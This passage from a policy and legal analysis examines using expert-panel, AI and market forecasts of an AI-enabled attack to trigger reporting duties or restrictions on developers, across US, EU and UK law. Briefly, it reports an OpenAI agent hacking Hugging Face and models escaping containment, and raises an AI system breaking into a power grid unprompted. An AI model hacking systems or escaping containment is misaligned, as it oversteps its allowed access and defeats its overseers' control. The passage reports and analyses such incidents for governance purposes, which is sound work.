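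Traders at the banks therefore asked the colleagues who submitted the rates to raise or lower them. Britain's financial regulator found more than 170 such requests at Barclays between 2005 and 2009 for the dollar rate alone. Some traders coordinated with other banks. During the financial crisis, banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. This was hard to prove because they were asked what rate they could borrow at, not what rate they had actually paid.

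Punishing a dishonest estimate is also difficult. In 2025 Britain's Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions for rigging LIBOR and a similar European rate. The trial judges had told the juries that an estimate influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be genuine. The Supreme Court held that the juries should have decided that question. A prosecutor would have similar trouble proving that a panel member who said 9% had not given a genuine estimate, even if the member believed 11%.

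Regulators eventually replaced dollar LIBOR with a rate calculated from actual overnight loans. The probability of an unprecedented attack can't be calculated from such transactions, so the integrity of the panel estimating it matters even more.

Credit ratings are a closer parallel, because the law made them valuable. From the 1930s, American regulators used ratings to decide which bonds banks could hold, and later how much capital financial firms needed. By the 1970s, bond issuers were paying the rating agencies to rate their bonds, so an issuer could take its business to whichever agency was most generous. The law professor Frank Partnoy called ratings "regulatory licenses", meaning that agencies sold relief from legal burdens along with their opinions.

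The results were worst for mortgage securities. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly due to honest errors about house prices, but the fees gave the agencies little reason to look for those errors. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. This took years because so many rules depended on ratings and regulators had to find substitutes.

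If an AI law let developers choose or pay the forecasters, forecasters could win business by giving low estimates of risk. The regulator should collect a levy from all developers and use it to pay the forecasters. Panel members should hold no shares in AI companies and should accept no work from them for two years after leaving the panel.

The regulator could also choose the panel by lottery from a register of qualified people, so that no official picks the members and lobbyists don't know in advance whom to approach. The register would have to be long, because a lottery wouldn't protect the panel if there were as few candidates as Chile's copper panel had in 2019.

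Keeping the members' names secret is a poor substitute, as the WHO found after 2009. The example rule, like Chile's, names the members but hides who gave which forecast. The regulator publishes that information after two years, when lobbyists can no longer use it to pressure members over a current forecast, but researchers can check whether members with certain connections gave unusually low or high answers.

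### Companies that control the evidence

Even honest forecasters depend on what developers tell them. Suppose a developer's model does alarmingly well on a hacking test in June, and the panel makes its forecast on July 1. If the panel knew the result, its median forecast would pass 10% and the restrictions would start on July 31, after the 30-day wait. But the developer doesn't publish the result until July 8. If nothing else happened before the next quarterly forecast on October 1, the restrictions would start three months late, saving the industry about $500 million.

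The example rule's daily AI forecast would shorten this delay. If the AI forecast doubled on July 8, the panel would have to answer again by July 22, and the restrictions could start on August 21. But the AI forecaster can only use information it has access to, so a developer that never publishes the result, or keeps the model for internal use, can avoid the restrictions for much longer.

Developers can also choose which results to report. If scores on a test vary by about five points from run to run around a true level of 50%, the lowest of ten runs will average about 42%. Companies already select results to get high scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on a popular AI leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Under a forecast trigger, a company would instead want a low score on dangerous abilities,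 which is easier to get because the company only has to try less hard.

The obvious remedy is to require companies to register every dangerous-capability test before running it and to report every result within days, whether or not they release the model. Registration would show the panel which results are missing. If the panel knows that a company ran a test in June and hasn't reported the result, it can assume that the result was bad. A company with a good result would then want to publish it, and companies would no longer benefit from withholding results.

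Such a duty can fail, as it has in medicine. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year of completion, with fines of over $10,000 a day. By the time of a 2020 study by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, the government had not yet fined anyone. The study covered more than 4,200 trials and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all.

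Penalties also have to match what a company gains. If hiding a result saves $500 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, a fine below $2.5 billion leaves the company better off on average. Few regulators could impose such a fine for a missing test report, so raising the chance of detection would be more practical. Rewards for employees who report hidden results would help, as would unannounced inspections. If they worked as planned, Abaluck's evaluators, which would read companies' code and research notes directly, would help most. The executive who certifies the reports would also take personal liability more seriously than a fine that the shareholders pay.

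A developer could still delay a test until after the forecast, or never run it. The rule should therefore set dates for the most important tests and let an outside laboratory run some of them.

### Which defenses have evidence behind them

No experiment has tested any of these defenses on a forecast that triggers a legal duty. The list below ranks them by how well evidence from markets, banking and medicine supports them, starting with the best supported.

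| Defense | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the forecast with an independent one | Traders on Manifold undid twice as much of the push when Metaculus had the same question; Betfair's prices exposed the distortion on Intrade | The second source may copy the first |
| Keep interested parties from choosing, paying or serving as forecasters | LIBOR and credit ratings both failed without this | Fewer qualified people remain |
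| Attract more traders | Larger Manifold markets undid about twice as much of the push | Expensive for rare events |
| Identify traders and investigate suspicious bets | Several cases in 2026 | Nobody knows how many insiders escape |
| Require disclosure, with penalties | Most sponsors of clinical trials eventually report | Weak without enforcement |
| Average prices over time | Raises the cost if other traders react quickly | Pushes on Manifold lasted for months |
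| Use a median or trimmed average | Limits the effect of absurd answers | Traders rigged LIBOR despite trimming |

The first defense, checking one source against another, is near the top partly because it also worked for LIBOR. In 2008 The Wall Street Journal compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debt and reported that several banks seemed to be understating their borrowing costs. Officials had heard similar complaints but took years to act, so a regulator needs a rule for when two sources disagree.

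Under the example rule, if the panel's median is less than half or more than double the AI forecast, an inspector from outside the agency checks for undisclosed interests, missing test reports and unusual trading. The panel's median still applies during the check, because the two forecasts may differ for good reasons and the AI forecast may be the wrong one.

The agency can set aside the panel's answer only if the inspector finds specific evidence of tampering. A replacement panel, drawn from the same register, then has two weeks to answer the same question.

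## Legal feasibility in the United States

Congress can almost certainly make a legal duty concerning AI depend on a forecast. The courts are more likely to object to who makes the forecast, because the Constitution limits the power Congress can give to private people or to officials Congress controls. The example rule's restrictions are legally secure only if a federal agency has the final say over the panel.

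### Laws that wait for a stated condition

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can pass a law that takes effect only when the executive branch finds that a stated condition holds. In Field v. Clark (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee, tea and hides duty-free but required the president to end this treatment for any country whose duties on American goods were "unequal and unreasonable". The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had already decided what would happen, and the president only had to determine whether the condition was met.

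In J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States (1928), the Supreme Court also upheld a law that worked more like a formula. The 1922 law told the president to adjust tariffs, by up to half, to make up for differences between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The Court held that Congress must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is the test judges still use. The Court has found that Congress failed this test only twice, both times in 1935.

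Courts have upheld regulations based on predictions. In Yakus v. United States (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a wartime law that let an official cap prices if they had risen too far or threatened to. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline under a law that let the agency regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The judges rejected the manufacturers' argument that the agency had to prove actual harm first.

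The example rule would give officials more guidance than any of these laws did, because it specifies the event, the 12-month window, the threshold and the duty. Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wants a stricter doctrine, wrote in a 2019 dissent that Congress may make a rule's application depend on executive fact-finding.

A developer could argue that a 10% risk isn't a fact, because nobody can look it up. Drafters could address this objection by making the condition a median forecast above 10% from a panel chosen in a specified way. Anyone can check the median, even though the risk itself remains a matter of judgment. But this would make the panel's legal status much more important.

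### Who may make the finding

In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected to giving such power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would bind. A panel that included employees of one AI developer would have the same problem.

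Three years later, in Currin v. Wallace, the Court upheld a law that let tobacco growers vote on whether federal inspection would apply at the markets where they sold their crop. Congress had written the inspection rule, and the growers could only accept or block it. The example rule's panel couldn't rewrite the restrictions either, but it would be imposing a duty on other people, whereas the growers were voting on a rule for their own markets.

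The law upheld in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins (1940) is a safer model. After the Court struck down its coal law in Carter Coal, Congress rewrote it so that industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the new law because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

The case closest to a forecast trigger is Bowsher v. Synar (1986), about the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law. The law set a limit for each year's deficit. The White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the coming deficit. If it was too far above the limit, the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, reviewed their figures and reported the cuts needed. The president then had to order exactly those cuts.

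The Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role because Congress could remove the comptroller general and the president couldn't. In effect, Congress had kept control of someone who was carrying out the law. An AI law therefore can't give the decisive finding to the GAO or any other body that answers to Congress, though such a body could publish a second opinion. A lower court had ruled that Congress could make budget cuts depend on economic forecasts, and the Supreme Court did not address that question.

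In 1987 Congress gave the White House budget office the job of making the final estimate. This solved the constitutional problem, but the forecast now came from an office that worked for the president, who had political reasons to prefer a low number. The cuts also depended only on the deficit projected at the start of the year, so no further cuts followed automatically if the projection proved too low. For fiscal 1990 the limit was $100 billion and the actual deficit was $221 billion, partly because of the cost of rescuing failed savings and loan associations. Congress abandoned the fixed deficit limits in 1990.

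### A private forecast that the Supreme Court accepted

The most useful recent case concerns the charge that phone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, projects the fund's expenses and the phone companies' revenue. The rate is projected expenses divided by projected revenue. With projected expenses of $2 billion and revenue of $8 billion, each company pays 25% of its revenue. If the nonprofit had instead projected revenue of $7.2 billion, the rate would be 27.8%, and a company with revenue of $100 million would owe $2.8 million more. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the rate, which takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

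Consumers' Research sued over the Universal Service Fund charge, which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit called a "misbegotten tax". The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court held that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the nonprofit only for non-binding advice. HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test* (2025) adds that the Court found "determinate standards" in the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* explains that the FCC had argued the law set out who had to pay, what the money was for, and six principles for the subsidies.

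This helps the legal case for a forecast trigger. The example rule's 30-day period for rebutting the panel's forecast works much like the FCC's 14-day period. But the nonprofit was mostly adding up expected bills under detailed FCC rules, so the commission could check its work, while nobody can recalculate a panel's judgment about an unprecedented attack. The FCC can also correct a bad projection in the next quarter's charge, but developers couldn't recover the money they lost to restrictions triggered by a bad forecast.

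Unlike the FCC's system, the example rule also lets the agency reject a forecast only if it has new evidence or an inspector has found tampering, so a court could conclude that the private panel, not the agency, was making the decision. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down a horse racing law because the Federal Trade Commission could reject a private body's rules only if they conflicted with the law, and couldn't change them. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the law. The AI agency should likewise be free to replace the panel's number with its own, as long as it publishes its reasons.

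Congress could instead make the panel's answer binding by turning its members into federal officers. The head of the agency would then have to appoint them, even if a lottery had picked them. The president might also be able to fire members over unwelcome forecasts, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from removal. An advisory panel avoids both problems, but a 1972 law requires most federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and make their records public. The example rule keeps secret for two years which member gave which forecast, so Congress would need to exempt the panel.

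### What an agency could do alone

An agency would have trouble imposing the restrictions without a new law. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute allows instead of deferring to the agency's reading. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance, and a $2 billion restriction on the most advanced AI models could well be such a rule. An agency could still run the two-year trial described earlier, which would bind nobody, and put a forecast trigger in its own contracts to buy AI services.

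Even if Congress passed a law, the agency would have to publish a draft rule, take comments and respond to the important ones. It should settle the question's wording, the choice of the median and the threshold at this stage. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to show a rational connection between the evidence and their choice. The cost-loss calculation would help explain why the threshold was 10%, but the agency would have to defend the estimates behind it.

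Judges give agencies considerable room to make predictions. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told courts to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The size of the risk is also unlikely to be a problem. In a 1980 case about benzene, the lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand risk of death could be significant and that one in a billion could not. A 10% risk of a huge blackout would easily count as significant if judges believed the estimate.

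Courts might not accept an agency's prediction for long without evidence that it is accurate. In 1993 an appeals court struck down an FCC policy that favored broadcasters who promised to run their own stations. The FCC had predicted that these stations would be better, but after 28 years it had no evidence that they were. The example rule's forecasts of smaller attacks would give the agency a track record to show a court.

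The agency must also disclose the technical material it relies on. In 2008 an appeals court faulted the FCC for withholding parts of staff studies it had relied on for a rule about internet service over power lines. A secret AI forecaster would be hard to defend for the same reason. The example rule mostly avoids this problem because its AI forecast can't trigger the duty.

Developers could probably sue each time the duty started. SCOTUSblog notes that Consumers' Research challenged the phone charge for several quarters. Suing before it starts may be difficult. A 1984 federal rule would have dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by 1989. When insurers challenged this trigger, an appeals court declined to rule because nobody knew whether it would ever take effect.

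Developers would therefore bring their main challenge when the forecast was already above 10%, and ask a judge to suspend the duty during the case. If the suspension lasted nine months, only three months of the 12-month duty would remain. The law should send such cases straight to one appeals court and set short deadlines. A deadline for challenging the original rule would also help, because under Corner Post v. Board of Governors (2024), the usual six-year limit starts only when a rule first harms the company that sues, so a new developer could challenge an old rule.

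Finally, Congress should specify that starting the duty applies an existing rule and doesn't create a new one. Otherwise the agency might have to take public comments again. A major new rule, such as one that costs the economy $100 million a year, also normally can't take effect for 60 days, and the example rule allows only 30.

### A market price, a median or a presumption

| What starts the duty | Who decides | Closest precedent | Main legal weakness |
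|---|---|---|---|
| A market price above the threshold | Traders | Laws that tie payments to market rates | Nobody reviews the number, and developers can trade |
| A panel median that the agency adopts | An official, each time | Sunshine Anthracite | The official may approve it without real review |
| A panel median that the agency must follow unless it rebuts it | An official, with a default | The FCC's phone charge | A court may think the default gives the panel too much power |

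Laws can use market prices. For example, Congress ties the interest rate on new federal student loans to a Treasury auction held each spring. But investors at that auction are lending the government money, and hardly any of them care what students will pay.

The California Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in Kugler v. Yocum (1968). It approved a proposal to pay firefighters in the city of Alhambra at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much, and the court saw this as a safeguard for Alhambra. A market created to trigger an AI duty would have no such safeguard, because some traders would bet in order to change the result.

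Having an agency adopt the median is the safest of the three options in court, because an official makes each decision and gives reasons that judges can review. The presumption is slightly riskier legally, but it is the better choice for the example rule because it makes it harder for the official to do nothing. An official should have to confirm, change or reject the median in writing within the 30 days, after developers have had a chance to respond. If no official does so in time, the duty starts automatically, as the phone charge does.

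### Which AI laws could include a trigger

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an office to oversee developers.

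Neither law gives a state agency general power to restrict a model because it is dangerous, but the example rule's 2% reporting duty would fit well in either. California, for example, could amend SB 53 to require monthly risk summaries whenever the panel's median is above 2%. The federal nondelegation doctrine doesn't bind state legislatures, but state constitutions have their own versions of it.

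Congress may override state laws that tie AI regulation to forecasts. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If enacted, it would probably block a California law that used forecasts to trigger restrictions on how developers build models.

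A Senate draft would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The example rule's restrictions would fit best in the Senate draft. If Congress is going to let an official block models anyway, a forecast trigger would make that power more predictable, because developers would know when the official has to decide and what number the decision starts from. The reporting duty would fit better in the House draft or the FRONTIER Act.

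### Whether an exchange could list the contract

A regulator that wanted a market forecast would also need a legal market. Prediction markets that take real money from the American public generally have to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A registered exchange can certify for itself that a new contract is legal and list it without prior review, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. But the CFTC can block a contract if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity and is contrary to the public interest.

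In June 2026 the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed new rules for these decisions. One of its examples is a contract on whether a cyberattack by a state-sponsored or politically motivated group shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours. The CFTC classed this attack as terrorism, and it is very close to the event in the example rule. A contract on a purely criminal attack would be no easier to list, because the proposed rules also cover unlawful activity.

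Vaguer wording wouldn't help either. If an exchange listed a contract on a million people losing power for a day, whatever the cause, the proposal would treat it as a contract on terrorism unless its terms ruled out an attack. A contract that ruled out attacks would be of no use to the regulator. The contract suggested earlier on large cyberattacks of any kind would have the same problem.

The CFTC worried that a trader might carry out an attack for the payout, or that someone planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to lower the price and mislead the authorities. It also thought that people who knew about a plot should report it to the authorities rather than trade on it.

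The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), the rule keeps the proposal's test, under which a contract involves an activity if an event in that activity determines the payout. There is no automatic ban, but EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects contracts on terrorism, assassination or war to fail in the "overwhelming majority" of cases. A review must begin within 10 days of listing, and the CFTC has until day 90 to issue an order. If it issues none, the contract can stay, but an AI law could hardly depend on a price that might disappear three months after trading began.

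The proposal was more favorable to contracts on an area's overall crime rate over a long period, which don't reward any particular crime. By the same reasoning, an exchange might be able to list a contract on the total number of cyberattacks reported nationwide in a year. The restrictions don't cover contracts on unemployment.

A contract on whether the agency will impose the example rule's duty would probably also be allowed. The proposal said that a contract on new airport screening would not involve terrorism, because its payout depends on a lawful government decision. A regulator could therefore have a market on its own decision, which helps to interpret the price of a contract on an attack, but no market on the attack itself. Contracts on an AI accident with no attacker might also be possible, but the CFTC's published examples don't settle how it would treat a contract on an AI system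 breaking into a power grid without anyone telling it to.

Even legal contracts are subject to an unresolved dispute with the states, many of which regard prediction markets as unlicensed gambling. The CFTC argues that most event contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract over which it has exclusive authority. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency issued a rule excluding licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed another to include event contracts. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, the aim is to confirm that the states have no authority over the markets. After *Loper Bright*, however, the courts will decide what legally counts as a swap. If the states win, exchanges could lose many of their traders.

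Congress could avoid most of this by authorizing an official market in the AI law itself. But an earlier attempt to create a government market on security threats ended a day after it became news. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, which Robin Hanson helped design. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. The project's website also showed an assassination and a missile attack as possible subjects.

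On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the Pentagon's planned Policy Analysis Market as a scheme for betting on terrorism. The Pentagon canceled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office behind it, soon resigned. Opponents could describe a subsidized market on hospital blackouts the same way. From 2011, American intelligence agencies paid for forecasting tournaments in which volunteers answered many similar questions about foreign conflicts and leaders, mostly without betting money. These tournaments caused no comparable outcry.

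## Legal feasibility in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act already contains part of a forecast trigger. A panel of independent experts can formally warn officials about an AI model, but officials only have to consider acting on the warning. A stronger trigger would probably be lawful if the European Commission kept the final decision. The UK Parliament has more freedom to create a trigger, but the UK has no frontier AI law to which it could be added.

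### How the AI Act classifies models

The Act's strictest rules for AI models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

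Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. This duty can therefore start with a prediction. The prediction is easy because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, training takes so much planning that companies allocate the computing power in advance. A company that commits on March 1 to a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission by March 15, perhaps months before the model exists.

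The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands unless the provider convinces the Commission. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can change the compute threshold with a delegated act, which amends the details of a law without a full legislative procedure. It must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act, it can lower the threshold as well as raise it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this to six. Those time limits are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments from July 2026 that did not change the classification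 rules.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. According to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. The text in force in late July still had the old figure.

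Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that the Act's mechanisms for change don't specify what information should prompt a change. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, since very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. A forecast could still be a useful prompt. For instance, legislators could require the Commission to review the compute threshold whenever a panel's median forecast passed 5%.

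A delegated act would be a poor way to impose the example rule's restrictions, though. It takes at least three months unless Parliament and the Council both waive the waiting period, and the EU treaties reserve the essential choices in a law for legislators. A $2 billion restriction and the probability that triggers it would almost certainly count as essential, so the EU would have to amend the Act.

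### What a qualified alert sets in motion

The scientific panel is the part of the Act closest to a forecast trigger. Under *Article 90*, it may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026 (number from the Commission, date from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

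The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to vote for an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can ask for more information if the alert is incomplete. Once the alert is complete, the office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model, move toward measures that include restricting or recalling the model, or close the alert.

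The panel's independence rules are close to those suggested earlier for the example rule. Members serve two-year terms and can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their names and declarations of interest.

An alert doesn't have to specify a defined event, a probability or a time horizon, and it creates no duties unless the AI Office acts. The first three gaps would be fairly easy to fill. A majority vote on whether a risk is above 10% gives practically the same answer as checking whether the median forecast is. The regulation lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts, so the panel could agree to vote on an alert whenever its median forecast passed a set level. This wouldn't require a new law, but the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, would have to agree.

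A harder problem is that an alert has to name the provider of a particular model. Suppose the risk of the attack in the example rule is 12%, and six companies' models each account for two percentage points. The total is above the threshold, but no single model's share comes close, so an alert would poorly suit a risk that the whole industry creates.

No alert or designation is publicly known as of early December 2026. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission had planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, when the duties for these models began, until August 2026, when it gained full powers to enforce them. But it appointed the panel only two months before that period ended.

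Enforcement has instead begun with past incidents. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face days before the new powers began. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats such incidents as the first test of the rules. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel contributed questions, which is useful work but does not involve forecasting.

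The office's capacity is another limit. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter in which the signatories warn EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' declarations about themselves, and ask for the capacity to verify them. Forecasters would rely on the same declarations.

### What the Commission can hand to others

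Delegating decisions to private bodies raises legal concerns in the EU, as it does in the United States. In Meroni v High Authority (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a decision requiring it to pay into a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, had let two private bodies run the fund. The Court of Justice annulled the decision. It held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined tasks that it can strictly supervise, but not decisions that involve wide discretion. It also objected that the private bodies didn't have to give reasons for their decisions, although the High Authority did.

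The Court relaxed the Meroni limits on delegation in 2014. Britain had challenged a law that let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The judges upheld the power because the law set conditions for using it, required the regulator to consult others and made any ban temporary. But that regulator is a public body whose decisions people can challenge in court, unlike the bodies in Meroni.

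A 2024 ruling on the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular showed that the doctrine still matters. An EU agency had drawn up the plan to wind down the bank, and the Commission had 24 hours to endorse it or object. The Court held that the plan had binding legal effect only because the Commission had endorsed it.

A rule that uses a panel median has a reasonable chance of being upheld under these cases, because legislators would choose the event, the threshold and the duty, and the panel would only estimate a probability. But the estimate is still a judgment, so the Commission, like an American agency, should have to confirm, change or reject the median. Under the example rule, the duty starts by default if officials stay silent for 30 days. This default is riskier than in the United States because judges might not accept silence as a decision.

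A market price would be much harder to defend, since traders are private parties who are accountable to no one and may want a particular result. EU law has used a price as an automatic trigger before, though. An emergency law of December 2022 would have capped European gas prices if, for three working days, the main price had stayed above €180 per megawatt-hour and at least €35 above a world reference price. The cap never took effect, and the law expired in January 2025. But governments wanted to limit the gas price itself, while the price of a contract on an AI attack is only evidence about the harm they want to prevent. National gambling laws are a further obstacle. In 2024 Polymarket blocked bets from France after the French gambling regulator began examining it.

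### Certainty, proportionality and reasons

People must be able to find out what the law requires of them. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport relied on a secret EU list of banned items to stop a passenger who was carrying tennis rackets. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that nobody could enforce an unpublished list against the public. The example rule would meet this standard if the regulator published the question, the method and each median before the duty began. Developers can't plan around a duty tied to a daily market price, even though the price is public, because a few trades might start the duty.

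EU institutions must also give reasons for their decisions, and they can't simply copy an expert group's answer. The Technical University of Munich tried to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission, which always followed its expert group, refused because the group thought a European model was equivalent. In 1991 the Court found that the group lacked the necessary expertise and that the Commission hadn't examined the case carefully. Officials who adopt a panel's median would likewise need to show that its members know the subject and give their own reasons for finding the forecast convincing. Giving reasons would be harder with a market price, which comes without any explanation.

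Officials can disagree with experts if they explain why. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on one of Pfizer's antibiotics in animal feed, even though a scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The judges said that officials can take precautions without proof of harm, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. A court might consider a risk hypothetical if the only support for it were a panel's median forecast of 11%, so the panel members' written evidence may matter more than the number.

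Finally, a measure must be proportionate, which means that it must serve its aim and that no milder measure would work as well. Based on the earlier comparison of duties, a reporting duty triggered at 2% would pass this test easily, but a pause to prevent this kind of attack would not.

### The German ruling on the emergency brake

No European court is known to have ruled on a law triggered by a forecast, but the German Constitutional Court has ruled on one triggered automatically by a measured number. Its decision of November 19, 2021 concerned the Covid-19 "emergency brake", which had imposed night curfews and contact limits wherever infections stayed above a set rate.

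The complainants argued that parliament had taken over the administration's job. The law applied automatically, so no official weighed local conditions or issued an order that could be challenged in the ordinary way. They also thought the curfews were disproportionate and the infection rate was a poor measure, partly because it depended on how many people took tests.

The court rejected all of this. It held that Parliament may restrict people's freedom directly by statute, and that those affected could still bring a constitutional complaint, as in this case. The aim of protecting lives and keeping hospitals working was important enough to justify restrictions. Where scientists are uncertain, judges ask only whether the legislature's assessment was tenable, and the court accepted the infection rate as an early sign of pressure on hospitals. It also counted in the law's favour that the limits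 applied only where infections were high and that the law expired after about ten weeks. But the court said that sweeping curfews are acceptable only in extreme danger.

This reasoning already covers a kind of forecast. Nobody could measure the number of hospital patients a month ahead, so parliament predicted it from the current week's infections, and the court accepted the prediction. But parliament made that prediction itself, using a federal institute's count of something observable. If a law relied on the median forecast of an expert panel, outsiders would make the prediction and there would be no count to check.

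A German law based on the example rule would therefore need a tenable reason to believe that a 10% median signals real danger. The two-year trial could provide one if the panel predicted smaller attacks well. The restrictions would also be easier to justify than a curfew, since they limit what companies sell and don't confine people to their homes. But they could last 12 months, which would make them harder to justify. German courts can strike down an initially justified law if its assumptions later prove wrong, which is another reason for the example rule to expire after five years.

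The decision applies to German law. An amendment to the AI Act would face the EU courts and the principles described above.

### What Parliament could do in Britain

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so an Act could make a panel's median forecast binding without any official's approval. More usually, an Act would let a minister bring the duty into force by regulations after taking expert advice.

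British drug law has a close model. Since 2011 the home secretary has been able to ban a new drug for up to a year if people are misusing it, or are likely to, and the misuse could be harmful. The home secretary must first consult an expert council or receive its recommendation. The ban takes effect at once but lapses after 40 days, not counting long recesses, unless both houses of Parliament approve it. The first such ban, on the ketamine-like drug methoxetamine, began in April 2012. An AI law could copy this almost exactly, with the panel's median forecast as the advice and the example rule's restrictions as the temporary measure.

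Ministers can ignore expert advice. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the recommendation of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, and that October it dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, for criticizing its policy. The Climate Change Act 2008 discourages this by requiring ministers to publish their reasons if they set an emissions limit that differs from the one their expert committee recommended. An AI law should include the same requirement, with a deadline.

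A minister who follows the panel every time could also be acting unlawfully if the Act leaves the decision to the minister. In 1970 a court quashed a planning decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. Parliament would have to write into the Act that the median is binding. Courts can also quash the regulations if they are irrational, go beyond the Act or breach human rights, which include a company's property rights.

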